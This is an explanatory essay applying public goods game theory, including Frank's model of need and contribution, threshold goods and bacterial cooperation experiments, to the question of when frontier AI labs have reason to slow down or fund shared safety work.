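# Threshold and linear public goods in AI safety: when labs have reason to contribute

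## Public goods, free riding and the ways contributions combine

A public good benefits all members of a group, whether or not they contributed to it. Street lighting is a standard example, since a lamp also serves the neighbours who did not pay for it. Some AI safety measures work in the same way. Suppose a frontier lab (a company whose AI models are at or near the most capable in existence) delays its next model by three months to give safety research time to catch up. The lab loses three months of sales and perhaps its lead over its rivals. If the delay makes a disaster less likely, the other labs benefit too, even though they gave up nothing.

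Whether a lab has reason to wait depends partly on what its waiting achieves. If safety improves a little with each lab that waits, one lab's delay adds the same amount of safety whatever the others do. If nothing improves until four labs out of five wait, the same delay may achieve nothing, or it may decide the outcome. In *A general model of the public goods dilemma*, the biologist Frank (2010) found that the pressure to contribute is high when a group's success requires the good, and weak when success hardly depends on it. That result concerns how badly a group needs a good, not how many members must contribute before the good appears. It therefore doesn't settle whether the difference between the two cases changes what a self-interested lab should do, or in which direction.

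### Free riding

Economists usually call a good public if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can shut anyone else out. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, sort goods by these two tests. Fish in the ocean fail the first test because one boat's catch leaves fewer for the rest. A satellite network fails the second because its owner can cut off anyone who does not pay. A stable climate passes both. By the same tests, "AI safety" covers a mixture of goods. A method for catching dangerous behaviour in a model is a public good if it is published but not if one company keeps it secret, although everyone still benefits from a lower risk of catastrophe.

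Blomquist and colleagues argue that markets may supply too little of the public part because a company pays the whole cost of its safety measures and captures only some of the benefit. However, they add that some safety work also makes models more capable. A lab gets a private return on such work, so it has less reason to leave it to others.

Free riding means enjoying a good while leaving others to produce it, like the flatmate who uses the clean kitchen and never cleans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives three conditions under which the temptation arises:

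- what each member receives depends mainly on how much the others contribute;
- a member's contribution probably costs that member more than it brings back;
- one member's choice has little effect on what the others do.

A member in this position can reason that if the others produce the good, it will arrive anyway, and if they don't, a single contribution will not bring it about. Either way, the member does better by not contributing. When everyone reasons like this, the group may end up without the good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this is a free rider problem without any free riders, because there is no good for anyone to benefit from. Five labs that all race ahead would be in that situation. If two labs slowed down and three did not, the three would be free riders in the ordinary sense.

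Contributing to a public good can mean giving something to a common effort, as when people volunteer for military service, or holding back from something harmful, as when factories limit their pollution. Labs can do the first by funding safety research that anyone may use, and the second by pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

### How much the group needs the good

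The pressure to contribute is a member's own gain from contributing minus its cost of contributing. Suppose a shopkeeper can shovel the snow from a pavement that several shops share. If the clear pavement brings her 30 euros of extra custom and the work takes 20 euros' worth of her time, the pressure is 10 euros, and she shovels even though the shops next door also profit. If it brings her only 15 euros, the pressure is minus 5 euros, and she waits for someone else to do it. The total benefit to the street may be large in both cases, but the pressure includes only her own share.

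In Frank's model, natural selection takes the place of deliberate calculation. His standard case is a microbe that secretes an enzyme to digest food outside the cell. Any neighbouring cell can absorb the digested food, so cells that secrete nothing benefit without spending resources on the enzyme. The pressure to contribute is the strength of selection for secreting it.

How much a group can gain from a public good depends on how well it would do without the good. Baseline success (s) is how well the group does when nobody provides the good. Dependence (d) is the share of the group's success that is lost without it, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). When full success counts as 1, s and d add up to 1, so high baseline success means low dependence. For example, if a village's households jointly maintain a water pump, and rain barrels would cover 60 per cent of the village's needs with the pump broken,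 s is 0.6 and d is 0.4. If the village had no other source of water, s would be 0 and d would be 1.

Nobody can measure d directly for AI labs. Someone who thinks the industry is heading for catastrophe unless labs act together will put it near 1, while someone who thinks each lab's own testing already prevents most harm will put it much lower. The two could still agree completely about how many labs a given measure needs.

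### Four ways in which contributions combine

A **linear** public good is one to which every contribution adds the same amount. *Dilemma of Dilemmas*, a paper on public goods games, gives the example of a potluck dinner, where each guest's dish adds to the meal. A **step-level** (or threshold) public good is provided in full once contributions reach a set level, and not at all below it. The paper's examples are a fund to build a new library and a committee that needs a certain number of people. The number of contributors needed to provide a step-level good is its critical mass (T). If a committee needs six members and five have agreed to serve, the sixth is pivotal because that person's choice decides whether the group reaches the threshold, while a seventh volunteer would not be pivotal.

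A small game in Abele and Stasser (2005), *Continuous versus Step-Level Public Good Games*, shows how a threshold changes the incentive to contribute. Three players hold four units each. Each unit a player keeps is worth 3 to that player. The experimenter multiplies the units in the common pool by six and divides the result equally, so each pooled unit pays 2 to every player. But if the pool holds fewer than nine units, it pays nothing and the contributors lose what they put in.

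Suppose two players have each contributed three units. If the third also contributes three, the pool reaches nine and she receives 18 from it, plus 3 from the unit she kept, for a total of 21. If she contributes nothing, the pool stays at six, below the threshold, and she has only the 12 from her own four units. She therefore does better to contribute. Without the threshold, and with the other numbers unchanged, contributing three still yields 21, but contributing nothing yields 12 from her own units and 12 from the pool, or 24, so she does better to keep everything.

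The threshold does not guarantee contributions, though. If the other two had given nothing, her four units would have fallen short of nine and been wasted. Everyone contributing nothing is therefore an equilibrium with or without the threshold, meaning that no player gains by changing course alone. The threshold adds further equilibria, one for every combination of contributions that totals exactly nine.

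David Hume had noticed something close to this by 1740. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he observes that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they own in common, because each sees that the whole project will collapse if he doesn't do his part. A thousand people could not, he thought, because each would look for an excuse to leave the work to the others. Hume's point was about group size, but his example also involves a threshold, since the project needs both neighbours. If one man working alone could usefully drain half the meadow, each would lose less by not doing his share.

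For both linear and step-level goods, only the total contribution matters, not who supplies it. In a 1983 paper, the economist Jack Hirshleifer drew attention to two cases where this fails. The smallest individual contribution sets the level of a **weakest-link** good, and the largest sets the level of a **best-shot** good. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* explains both with city walls. If a single wall surrounds the city, an attacker will try its lowest point, so extra height elsewhere is wasted. If there are several walls, one behind another, and only the highest matters, the lower ones add no protection.

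*Why we need to focus on global public goods*, published in Resources, gives modern examples of weakest-link and best-shot goods. Smallpox eradication was a weakest-link good because it needed every country's active cooperation. The last case of endemic smallpox occurred in Somalia in 1977, and if health workers there had failed to contain it, the disease would still be around. Deflecting an asteroid would be a best-shot good, since one successful mission would protect everyone.

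Hirshleifer found that these differences affect who contributes and how much. According to Varian's summary of the paper, members match each other's contributions to a weakest-link good, and they can settle at any common level from zero up to a maximum set by one member's preferences. With a best-shot good, it is generally efficient for only the members with the lowest costs to contribute.

Slides for a 2023 United Nations talk (UN DESA, 2023) list eight types rather than four, including "weaker link" and "better shot", which soften Hirshleifer's two extremes. Researchers also disagree about whether the linear or the threshold model is the more misleading picture of real goods. Archetti and Scheuring (2011), in *Game theory of public goods in one-shot social dilemmas without assortment*, know of no linear public good outside artificial experiments. The benefit of an enzyme, for instance,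 usually levels off as its concentration rises. Abele and Stasser object instead that psychologists have run a great many threshold experiments, although most of the real problems those experiments are meant to represent have no threshold. For example, each additional cow on a common pasture does a bit more damage, without any particular cow ruining it.

Both pairs recommend an S-shaped curve, on which early and late contributions add little and those in the middle add a lot. Archetti and Scheuring's version has one parameter for where the steep part lies and another for how steep it is. The curve becomes a step when it is steep enough and approaches a straight line as it flattens. Archetti and Scheuring also find that the equilibria move only slightly as the steepness changes, unless the curve is nearly straight. That is some reason to study the pure step even for measures whose real threshold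 is blurred, as long as the blur does not make the curve almost a line.

### Two separate questions

How much a group depends on a good does not determine how contributions to it combine. People bailing out a leaking lifeboat depend on the bailing completely, yet each bucket removes about as much water as the last, so the good is vital but roughly linear. A group discount on theatre tickets that requires ten buyers is a step-level good, but a minor one, since the play goes ahead either way. Frank's equations also represent the two separately. Baseline success is a constant, s, in the group's benefit, while an exponent determines whether further contributions bring rising or falling returns.

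Well-known examples tend to blur the distinction because they are extreme in both respects. Resources confidently predicts that somebody would deflect an asteroid on course to wipe out humanity, and says that a single country would find it worthwhile to do so alone. The case supports that confidence because everything is at stake, which makes dependence as high as it can be, and because one country's effort is enough. If the deflection needed equal effort from 150 countries, the stakes would be the same, but the confidence would be much harder to justify. If the asteroid would only break some windows, one country's effort would still be enough, but that country might not bother.

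### Five labs

A simple example lets us vary the answer to each question while holding the other fixed. Five equal labs each decide whether to contribute to a shared safety measure. Full success, meaning that the technology develops without a disaster and the labs prosper, is worth B = 100 to each lab, in arbitrary units. Contributing costs a lab c = 25, which includes the money it spends and the ground it loses to its rivals. Dependence, d, is 1 unless stated otherwise, which means the labs have nothing without the measure.

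Write g for the fraction of the good that the labs manage to produce, from 0 to 1. Each lab then receives

(1 − d) × B + d × B × g,

and a lab that contributes subtracts c from this. The first term is what the labs have in any case, and the second is what the measure adds. With n labs contributing, a linear good has g = n/5. A step-level good has g = 1 if n is at least T, and g = 0 otherwise.

If each lab can only contribute or not, Hirshleifer's two cases are also threshold goods: a weakest-link good needs all five labs (T = 5) and a best-shot good needs one (T = 1). They differ from threshold goods once labs can contribute in part, or once some labs matter more than others.

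The example simplifies the labs' position. The labs choose once, at the same time, and know all the numbers. The cost also stays at 25 however many others join, whereas a real lab that delays a model probably loses more ground if its rivals don't delay theirs.

People who think about AI safety disagree about the shape of g. Some think it stays near zero until a critical mass of labs takes part, while others think it rises gradually with each lab that joins. A third view is that which labs contribute matters more than how many.

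## Frank's result: pressure to contribute rises with a group's need for the good

Whatever the shape of g, a lab's decision also depends on how badly the labs need the good, which is the subject of Frank's model. The model describes natural selection, but its logic is easier to see with five farmers who share an irrigation canal. Each farmer divides the season between maintaining the canal and working his own field. In a desert, the fields produce nothing unless the canal is running, so a farmer gives up little by maintaining it. In a rainy valley, the fields produce food even without the canal, so he gives up part of a good harvest for every hour he spends on it.

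### Success as a product

Frank writes an individual's fitness, w, as the product of what the individual keeps after contributing and what its group provides:

w = [(1 − c(y)) / (1 − c(z*))] × [b(z) / b(z*)]

Here y is the individual's own contribution and c(y) is its cost. The average contribution in the individual's group is z, and b(z) is the resulting benefit to each member. The average contribution across the population's many groups is z*. Dividing by the values at z* gives a typical individual a fitness of 1. The individual can't affect those denominators, so they don't change which contribution maximizes its fitness.

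In the simplest version, a contribution of y costs y, and the group's benefit is s + z, where s is baseline success. Without the denominators, an individual's success is then

(1 − y) × (s + z).

For a farmer, 1 − y is the share of the season left for his field, s is the rain, and z is the water from the canal.

Suppose none of the five maintains the canal, and one of them considers giving it a hundredth of his time. This would raise the group average by 0.002. If s is 0.1, his success rises slightly, from 0.1 to 0.99 × 0.102, or about 0.101. If s is 0.3, it falls from 0.3 to 0.99 × 0.302, or about 0.299. His work adds the same amount of water in both cases, but the time he gives up is worth three times as much when there is more rain.

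### What r measures

One farmer's contribution has a weight of one fifth in the group's average. Frank uses r for the slope of the group average on an individual's contribution. If an individual contributes one unit more than usual, its group's average tends to be r units higher. In a group of N members who behave independently, r is 1/N.

r is larger when members resemble each other. Frank (2009), in *Evolutionary Foundations of Cooperation and Group Cohesion*, uses the example of siblings, whose genes are correlated by one half. In a group of five siblings, r is 1/5 for the individual's own share plus 4/5 × 1/2 for the others, or 0.6. In a group of similar cells, a cell that secretes a lot of enzyme tends to have neighbours that also secrete a lot, so it benefits from their enzyme as well as its own.

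Kinship is one possible source of this correlation. Individuals may also choose partners who behave as they do, or an outside influence may lead everyone in a group to behave alike. In the model, r measures the correlation whatever its cause.

### The stable contribution

A small increase in y has a marginal cost to the individual, C, and goes along with an increase of r in the group average, each unit of which brings the individual a marginal benefit, B. The pressure to contribute is therefore

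r × B − C.

Biologists know the condition that this be positive as Hamilton's rule. Selection favours larger contributions when the pressure is positive and smaller ones when it is negative. It settles at an evolutionarily stable strategy, which is a contribution such that, once everyone makes it, no individual does better by giving slightly more or slightly less. To find it, Frank sets the pressure to zero, which gives

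r × b′/b = c′/(1 − c),

with everything evaluated at z*. The primes stand for rates of change. On the left is the proportional rise in the group's benefit, weighted by r, and on the right is the proportional fall in what the individual keeps.

Frank also allows for a startup cost, k, which an individual pays if it contributes at all. A bacterium, for example, may have to switch on a complex pathway before it can make any enzyme. The cost of contributing y is then k + y. Since the cost and the benefit, s + z, both rise by one for each extra unit, b′ and c′ are both 1, and the condition becomes

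r / (s + z*) = 1 / (1 − k − z*).

Multiplying out gives r(1 − k − z*) = s + z*, and therefore

z* = [r(1 − k) − s] / (1 + r).

If s is greater than r(1 − k), the formula gives a negative number, and the stable contribution is zero.

For the five farmers, r is 1/5, and we set k to 0 to leave out the startup cost. If they depend on the canal completely, s is 0 and z* is 0.2/1.2, or about 0.17. A farmer who gives a sixth of his time, like the other four, has a success of 5/6 × 1/6, or 0.139. If he gave either nothing or twice as much while the others still gave a sixth, his success would fall to 0.133.

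To restate the result in terms of dependence, we need to adjust the units. Up to now s and d have added up to 1, because full success counted as 1. In Frank's formula the most that the good can add counts as 1, so the full benefit is s + 1. The share of it that the group loses without the good is d = 1/(1 + s), which is the same as s = (1 − d)/d. With no startup cost, the stable contribution is then

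z* = 1 − 1/[d(1 + r)].

With r = 1/5, contributions drop to zero once d falls to 1/1.2, or about 0.83. The table shows the results for a group of five as baseline success rises.

| Baseline success (s) | Dependence (d) | Stable contribution (z*) | Each member's success | Best common contribution | Each member's success if all gave that |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
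| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

Frank's "relatively high" means high only by comparison. Even a group that depends completely on the good settles at a third of the contribution that would be best for everyone. A group that would lose four fifths of its benefit without the good gets no contributions, even though every member would be much better off if all contributed. The level of need below which nobody contributes also rises with the size of the group. With independent members, it is about 0.67 for a group of two and 0.91 for a group of ten.

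Startup costs make contributions harder to sustain than the formula suggests, because an evolutionarily stable strategy in Frank's sense only has to withstand small changes. For five independent members with s = 0 and k = 0.2, the formula gives a contribution of 0.13 and a success of 0.089. But a member that stopped contributing altogether would also save the startup cost, raising its success to 0.107. In this example, the formula's solution withstands such a withdrawal only if k is at most 0.04. When a safety measure has a high startup cost but costs little to extend, labs are therefore tempted to contribute nothing.

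### Need without a threshold

The group's benefit in this model, s + z, is linear, so there is no critical mass. The cut-off at 0.83 is the level of need below which a self-interested member gives nothing, and it does not depend on how many others give. Frank's method would not work for a pure step-level good, because a slightly larger contribution adds nothing on either side of the step.

Frank does look at curved costs and benefits. He replaces y with y to the power β in the cost and z with z to the power α in the benefit. A power above 1 means that each further unit counts for more than the last, and a power below 1 means that it counts for less. When α and β are equal, the stable contribution is

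z* = {[r(1 − k) − s] / (1 + r)} to the power 1/α.

Stable contributions are thus larger when returns accelerate and smaller when they diminish. For five members with s = 0 and k = 0, the stable contribution is 0.41 when both powers are 2, 0.17 for straight lines, and 0.03 when both powers are 1/2. The curvature doesn't change the cut-off, so contributions still fall to zero when s reaches r(1 − k).

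Contributions behave differently when the powers α and β differ. Suppose the benefit is linear but the cost accelerates (α = 1, β = 2), so the first steps have very little cost. Frank's condition then gives a contribution of 0.30 at s = 0, 0.22 at s = 0.2 and 0.09 at s = 1. Contributions shrink as the group's need falls, but they never reach zero. Similarly, a lab might take low-cost precautions even if it thought the industry would do fairly well without them.

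When the exponents are swapped (α = 2, β = 1), the benefit accelerates while the cost rises linearly. At s = 0.02, a group of five then has two stable outcomes. Either each member gives about 0.22 or nobody gives anything. Which outcome the group reaches depends on what members expect of each other, much as with a step-level good. Above about s = 0.03, only the outcome with no contributions is stable. In this case, a group can fail to produce the good even when it needs it almost completely.

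### When costs and benefits add

All of this depends on members giving up a share of their own success when they contribute. If the farmers gave up a fixed daily wage to work on the canal, rather than time in their own fields, a day's digging would cost them the same in the desert as in the rainy valley.

Costs and benefits add in this way in the public goods game that experimenters usually run with people. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) describes the traditional version, in which four players start with 20 units each, and the experimenter multiplies whatever they pool by 1.6 and divides it equally. A player who contributes a unit gives up 1 and gets back 1.6/4, or 0.4. Giving every player an extra 100 units at the end would raise their baseline success but wouldn't change this marginal return.

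The same can happen in a biological model. In *Resource heterogeneity and the evolution of public goods cooperation*, Stilwell, O'Brien and colleagues (2020) write a bacterium's growth rate as R × y − x², where R is the supply of general nutrients, y is what the cell's neighbours produce of the public good and x is what the cell itself produces. The stable contribution is R × r/2. If an outside source added a constant s to the growth rate, it would speed up contributors and non-contributors equally, so the stable contribution would still be R × r/2.

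Dependence can matter even when costs and benefits are additive, if a higher baseline reduces what the good can add. This happens in the five-lab example because full success is fixed at 100. If the good is linear, a lab that contributes gains 20 × d at a cost of 25, so the pressure to contribute is −5 when d is 1 and −15 when d is 0.5. The pressure rises with dependence, as in Frank's model, but for a different reason, and in this case it never becomes positive.

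Now suppose that a lab that contributes gives up a quarter of whatever success it has, instead of a flat 25. When d is 1 and nobody else contributes, a lab that stays out has nothing, while one that contributes keeps three quarters of 20, or 15. A second and a third lab also gain by joining, but a fourth would only break even. With d at 0.75, two labs contribute, and below 0.625 none do. The good is still linear, and a lab that contributes while all the others do still gives up 25. Three labs now contribute when d is 1, where none did before, because the amount a lab gives up now depends on its success.

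### Bacteria and iron

Frank suggests testing the role of baseline success by changing how much microbes need a public good, and he cites an experiment by Rolf Kümmerli and colleagues that did so. The bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* needs iron, and when iron is scarce, it secretes pyoverdine, a molecule that binds iron so that cells can absorb it. Making pyoverdine takes resources, but any nearby cell with the right receptor can use it. A cell that has plenty of iron can grow without pyoverdine, so adding iron raises baseline success.

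Kümmerli and colleagues grew the bacteria in media with different amounts of available iron and compared how much pyoverdine the cells made. The cells made more when iron was scarce, as Frank's model predicts. They made less when they were densely packed, and more when non-producing "cheats" were exploiting them.

Frank describes this as an evolutionary response, but the experiment was about plasticity, an organism's ability to adjust to its surroundings. The cells raised or lowered their production, and no new type of cell had to take over. Past natural selection may have shaped how they adjust, so the result supports the model indirectly.

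*Ecology drives the evolution of diverse social strategies in Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (Figueiredo, Wagner and Kümmerli, 2021) reports a later experiment in which the bacteria could evolve, and the results went against the prediction. The researchers kept 216 populations for 200 days, or about 1,200 generations, at three levels of iron and three of viscosity. Mutants that made more pyoverdine than their ancestors spread where iron had been added, although the researchers had expected production to fall there. Cheats became common only in liquid medium with little iron, where the group needed pyoverdine most.

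The cheats' success in liquid fits the model. In a well-mixed liquid, a mutant's neighbours are mostly unlike it, so r is close to zero and the formula gives almost no contribution at any level of need. Figueiredo and colleagues found that overproducers spread in thick media, where relatives stay together and r is higher. This also fits the model. The rise in production with added iron does not, at least if iron changes only s.

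But iron also changes the cost. Cells short of iron make a lot of pyoverdine, so a cheat that makes none avoids a large cost. *Community composition drives siderophore dynamics in multispecies bacterial communities* (O'Brien, Culbert and Barraclough, 2023) points out that, paradoxically, selection strongly favours cheating just when iron-binding molecules bring large benefits. Frank's formula leaves this out because it keeps the cost of a given contribution fixed while s varies.

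Granato and Kümmerli (2017), in *The path to re-evolve cooperation is constrained in Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, cite earlier work in which cooperation held up at intermediate levels of iron, where pyoverdine was still useful but cells invested less in it. For their own experiment, they took two mutants that already made little pyoverdine and let 36 populations evolve for about 200 generations. Of the 720 clones they then tested, 29 had lost much or all of their remaining production. The 12 descended from one mutant all came from populations with little iron, where they could exploit their neighbours. Of the 17 descended from the other, 16 came from populations with plenty of iron, where pyoverdine had become useless. Frank's model would lead us to expect the loss through disuse. The loss under scarcity suggests that the burden of contributing can rise along with the need for the good, and may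 outweigh it.

### Members with more to give

Frank's other main result is that better-endowed members contribute more, even if all of them are selfish. He gives each member resources of 1 + δ, where δ is its surplus or shortfall compared with the average. With straight-line costs and benefits, and provided that nobody's shortfall is larger than the average contribution, each member's stable contribution is

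z* + δ.

A member with more resources than average gives away all of the extra, and a member with less reduces its contribution by the full shortfall. With r = 1/5 and s = 0, an average member gives 0.17 and keeps 0.83. A member with 10 per cent more resources gives 0.27 and one with 10 per cent less gives 0.07, so both also keep 0.83. This is again because success is a product. Giving one more unit takes a smaller proportion of what a member has left when it has more, so the richer member gives more.

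The equality no longer holds once poorer members give nothing, since they can't give any less. Suppose s is 0.2, the level at which five equal members stop contributing, and one member has resources of 1.5 while the other four have 1. The rich member then gives 0.25 and the others give nothing. It still ends up with more than they do, and they benefit from its contribution. An unequal group can therefore produce some of a good when an equal group with the same baseline success would produce none.

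The bacterial evidence on this point is indirect. In *Resource supply and the evolution of public-goods cooperation in bacteria*, Brockhurst, Buckling and colleagues (2008) grew *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, which can build a shared film at the surface of its broth, at five nutrient levels from one-eighth to twice the standard concentration. After 16 days, the share of film-builders was higher where nutrients were richer. In shaken tubes, where no film can form and trying to build one only hinders growth, the film-builders' growth disadvantage shrank as nutrients increased. But the study compared richer and poorer populations, whereas Frank's result is about richer and poorer members of the same group.

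They also separate two kinds of resource that are easy to confuse. Extra nutrients are raw material for producing the good, so they make contributing easier. Extra oxygen would probably have discouraged contributing, because the film provides access to oxygen and bacteria that already have it don't need a film. An AI lab with more money is like bacteria with more nutrients, while a lab that believes its own precautions already protect it is closer to bacteria with more oxygen.

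### From bacteria to labs

Labs choose their behaviour, whereas bacteria inherit most of theirs. Frank argues that the same reasoning can apply to people, since by "evolutionary" he means only that successful behaviour tends to become more common. People who pursue their own interest by trial and error may end up with the same behaviour that natural selection would produce. But trial and error works poorly for a catastrophe that can happen only once, so labs would have to work out the consequences in advance. Their choices would then depend on their estimate of the dependence, d. If the true d is 0.95 and a lab's leaders put it at 0.5, they have no reason to contribute under the model.

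For Frank's result to hold for labs, they must also care how well they do in absolute terms, as they might if a disaster would ruin the leader along with everyone else. In Frank's model there are many groups, and a member of a productive group gains on members of other groups even while it falls behind others in its own group. Brockhurst and colleagues also mixed pyoverdine producers with cheats in single populations, where they competed only with each other, and the producers did not outgrow the cheats at any nutrient level. The frontier labs are likewise a single group. If a lab cared only about its rank among them, the group's benefit would cancel out, because every lab receives the same b(z), and contributing would be a pure loss at any level of dependence.

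For five equal labs that decide independently, r is 1/5. Whether r should be higher when labs tend to behave alike is less clear. Under natural selection, any correlation between a contributor and its group matters, but a lab that deliberates would normally count only the effects of its own choice. Suppose two labs both delay a model because they have seen the same alarming test result. Their behaviour is correlated, but each would have benefited from the other's delay even if it had not delayed its own model. If one lab instead delays because the other did, the lab that moved first can reasonably count both delays.

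Labs could also change their incentives. In Frank's 2009 model, group members can spend some of their resources on policing, which limits what anyone can gain at another's expense and so ties each member's success more closely to the group's. An enforceable rule that delayed every lab equally would have a similar effect, although the labs would still have to agree to pay for enforcement.

Finally, the cost of safety would have to grow with a lab's success. This isn't always true even in bacteria. Sexton and Schuster (2017), in *Nutrient limitation determines the fitness of cheaters in bacterial siderophore cooperation*, found that making pyoverdine reduces fitness only when growth is limited by the carbon or nitrogen it is made from. Cheats spread when carbon was the limiting nutrient but not when phosphorus was. A safety team's salaries are a flat cost that a lab pays whether or not the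 industry thrives. The sales lost to a three-month delay are closer to a share of success, since they are worth a great deal in a thriving industry and nothing after a catastrophe. But a delay also lets rivals gain ground, and that loss can grow for the same reason that the need for pacing does. If every lab speeds up, the group has a more urgent need to slow down, but the first lab to do so falls further behind.

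## The view that AI safety needs a critical mass of labs

A lab that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals and may change nothing. But if averting a disaster takes three labs out of five and two have already slowed down, the third is pivotal. In the five-lab example, even a completely selfish lab would join, since it gives up 25 to secure a future worth 100.

People who hold this view can point out that a few labs acting alone may achieve very little. If two labs stop short of a dangerous capability and three carry on, the dangerous models arrive almost as soon as they otherwise would. If most of the frontier slows down, the remaining labs have less reason to hurry, and governments may find it easier to make them follow. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a model of competing labs, one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, which supports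 the first half of this argument. The risk of catastrophe in the model is 75 per cent when the labs race and 4.1 per cent when a common rule sets the share of computing power that every lab puts into research. But these figures compare no coordination with full coordination, and the claim about a critical mass concerns what happens in between, as a second, third and fourth lab join.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a consensus among American AI leaders that a slowdown may soon be necessary but that no lab can risk slowing down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. A lab that can't risk slowing down alone may be in that situation, or it may be waiting for a critical mass, in which case it would slow down if enough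 other labs were ready to do the same.

### The chance of being pivotal

A lab usually has to decide without knowing what the others will do. Suppose it thinks that each of the other N − 1 labs will join with probability p, independently of the rest. Its own contribution matters only if exactly T − 1 of them join. If fewer join, the good fails even with its help, and if more join, the good appears without it. The chance that the lab is pivotal is therefore

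C(N − 1, T − 1) × p^(T − 1) × (1 − p)^(N − T),

where C(N − 1, T − 1) is the number of ways to pick T − 1 labs out of N − 1. With five labs and a critical mass of three, there are six ways to pick two of the other four. A given pair joins with probability p², and the remaining two stay out with probability (1 − p)², so the chance is 6p²(1 − p)².

A pivotal lab gains everything that depends on the good, d × B. A lab that isn't pivotal gains nothing by joining, but it still pays c. This gives

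pressure = d × B × (chance of being pivotal) − c.

Each contribution to a linear good adds 1/N of the good, whatever the other labs do, so 1/N replaces the chance of being pivotal:

pressure = d × B × 1/N − c.

Frank's finding that pressure rises with need holds for both linear and threshold goods, because d appears in both formulas. With a threshold, though, the effect of d depends on what a lab expects the others to do. If the lab is almost certainly not pivotal, even complete dependence gives it hardly any reason to join.

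### Three labs out of five

The table shows what a lab gains by joining, before it pays the cost of 25, when B is 100 and d is 1.

| Chance that each other lab joins (p) | Linear good | Step-level good, T = 3 | Step-level good, T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 4.9 | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | 20 | 26.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 37.5 | 6.3 |
| 0.7 | 20 | 26.5 | 24.0 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 4.9 | 65.6 |

As before, a selfish lab never contributes to the linear good. If the threshold is three labs, it joins when each of the others is about as likely to join as not. The gain from joining is 37.5 when p is 0.5, almost twice the gain from the linear good. It falls to 4.9 when p is 0.1, because two other labs rarely join, and to 4.9 again when p is 0.9, because at least three others nearly always do.

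In a pure equilibrium, each lab definitely joins or definitely stays out. This game has two kinds. In one, nobody joins, because a lone joiner would give up 25 and gain nothing. In the other, exactly three labs join. If one of the three left, it would save 25 but lose 100, and a fourth lab would give up 25 without adding anything. Palfrey and Rosenthal analysed this game in *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods* (1984) and found that, in general, the efficient number of contributors is an equilibrium.

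The five labs can form a group of three in ten ways, and they will disagree about which is best. A lab that joins ends up with 75, while one that stays out ends up with 100. Each lab would therefore like three of the others to slow down while it stays out.

There are also mixed equilibria, in which each lab joins with probability p. The gain from joining must then equal the cost, as otherwise a lab would prefer one option. Setting 6p²(1 − p)² equal to 0.25 gives p of about 0.29 and 0.71. At the lower value, at least three labs join 14 per cent of the time, and each lab's expected payoff is about 7. At the higher value, at least three join 86 per cent of the time, and the expected payoff is about 68.

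Suppose that labs become more inclined to join when the pressure is positive and less inclined when it is negative. If p starts just below 0.29, the pressure is negative and p falls to zero. If p starts just above 0.29, the pressure is positive and p rises to 0.71. Above 0.71, the pressure is negative again, so p falls back to 0.71. Zero and 0.71 are therefore stable, and cooperation can sustain itself only once p exceeds 0.29.

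The stability of 0.71 depends on the labs being interchangeable. If everyone comes to believe that one lab is slightly more likely to join, the others become slightly less likely to be pivotal. They then hold back, which gives the first lab more reason to join. Among five labs that know each other by name, this would probably continue until three had joined and two had not.

Now let d be 0.5, so that each lab has 50 even if the measure fails. A pivotal lab gains 50 by joining, which is more than 25, so both kinds of pure equilibrium still exist. The mixed equilibria no longer do. Even at p = 0.5, the gain is only 0.375 × 50, or 18.75, so a lab that has to guess what the others will do stays out. In this example, d must be above 0.25 for labs that can agree in advance on who will join, and above 0.67 for labs that each join with some probability.

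### The average over all expectations

A threshold gives a lab more reason to join at some values of p and less at others. These effects cancel out exactly. If we average the chance of being pivotal over all values of p from 0 to 1, we get

C(N − 1, T − 1) × (T − 1)! × (N − T)! / N! = 1/N,

because the average of p^(T − 1)(1 − p)^(N − T) over that range is (T − 1)!(N − T)!/N!. The result does not depend on T. A lab that has no idea how cooperative its rivals are, and treats every value of p as equally likely, should think it equally likely that zero, one, two, three or four of them will join. Whatever the critical mass, one of those five numbers makes it pivotal, so its chance is one in five. Its expected gain is 20, exactly as with a linear good.

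A threshold therefore concentrates the incentive to contribute in cases where a lab is pivotal, without raising the average incentive. Someone who expects a critical mass to motivate selfish labs also has to explain why the labs would expect to be pivotal. The best explanation is that they can talk to each other. If two labs credibly commit and two others refuse, the fifth lab knows that it is pivotal and would gain 100 by joining. With a linear good, discussion would leave that gain at 20.

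Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, found that when a group grows but its critical mass does not, each member's payoff and the chance of success both fall in the best mixed equilibrium. In their example, six contributors are necessary and the cost of contributing is a fifth of the benefit. If the group has more than 22 members, the only equilibrium in which all members behave alike is for nobody to contribute.

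The same thing happens if the critical mass stays at three fifths of the labs. The largest possible gain is 37.5 with five labs, 26 with ten labs that need six, and 21 with fifteen that need nine. Fifteen labs could still agree on which nine should join, but they couldn't leave it to chance. The small number of frontier labs therefore supports the critical-mass view.

The barrier at 0.29 exists because a lab loses its contribution even when too few others join. Palfrey and Rosenthal also considered a version that refunds contributions if the good is not provided. With a refund and d = 1, the pressure in the five-lab example is positive for every p between 0 and 0.73, so there is no barrier. The result is the same if joining takes a quarter of a lab's success instead of a flat 25. A lab that expects ruin unless the measure works would then risk nothing by joining early, because it would have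 no success to lose if the measure failed. If d is 0.5, however, a lone joiner gives up a quarter of 50 and gets nothing in return.

### Models of collective risk

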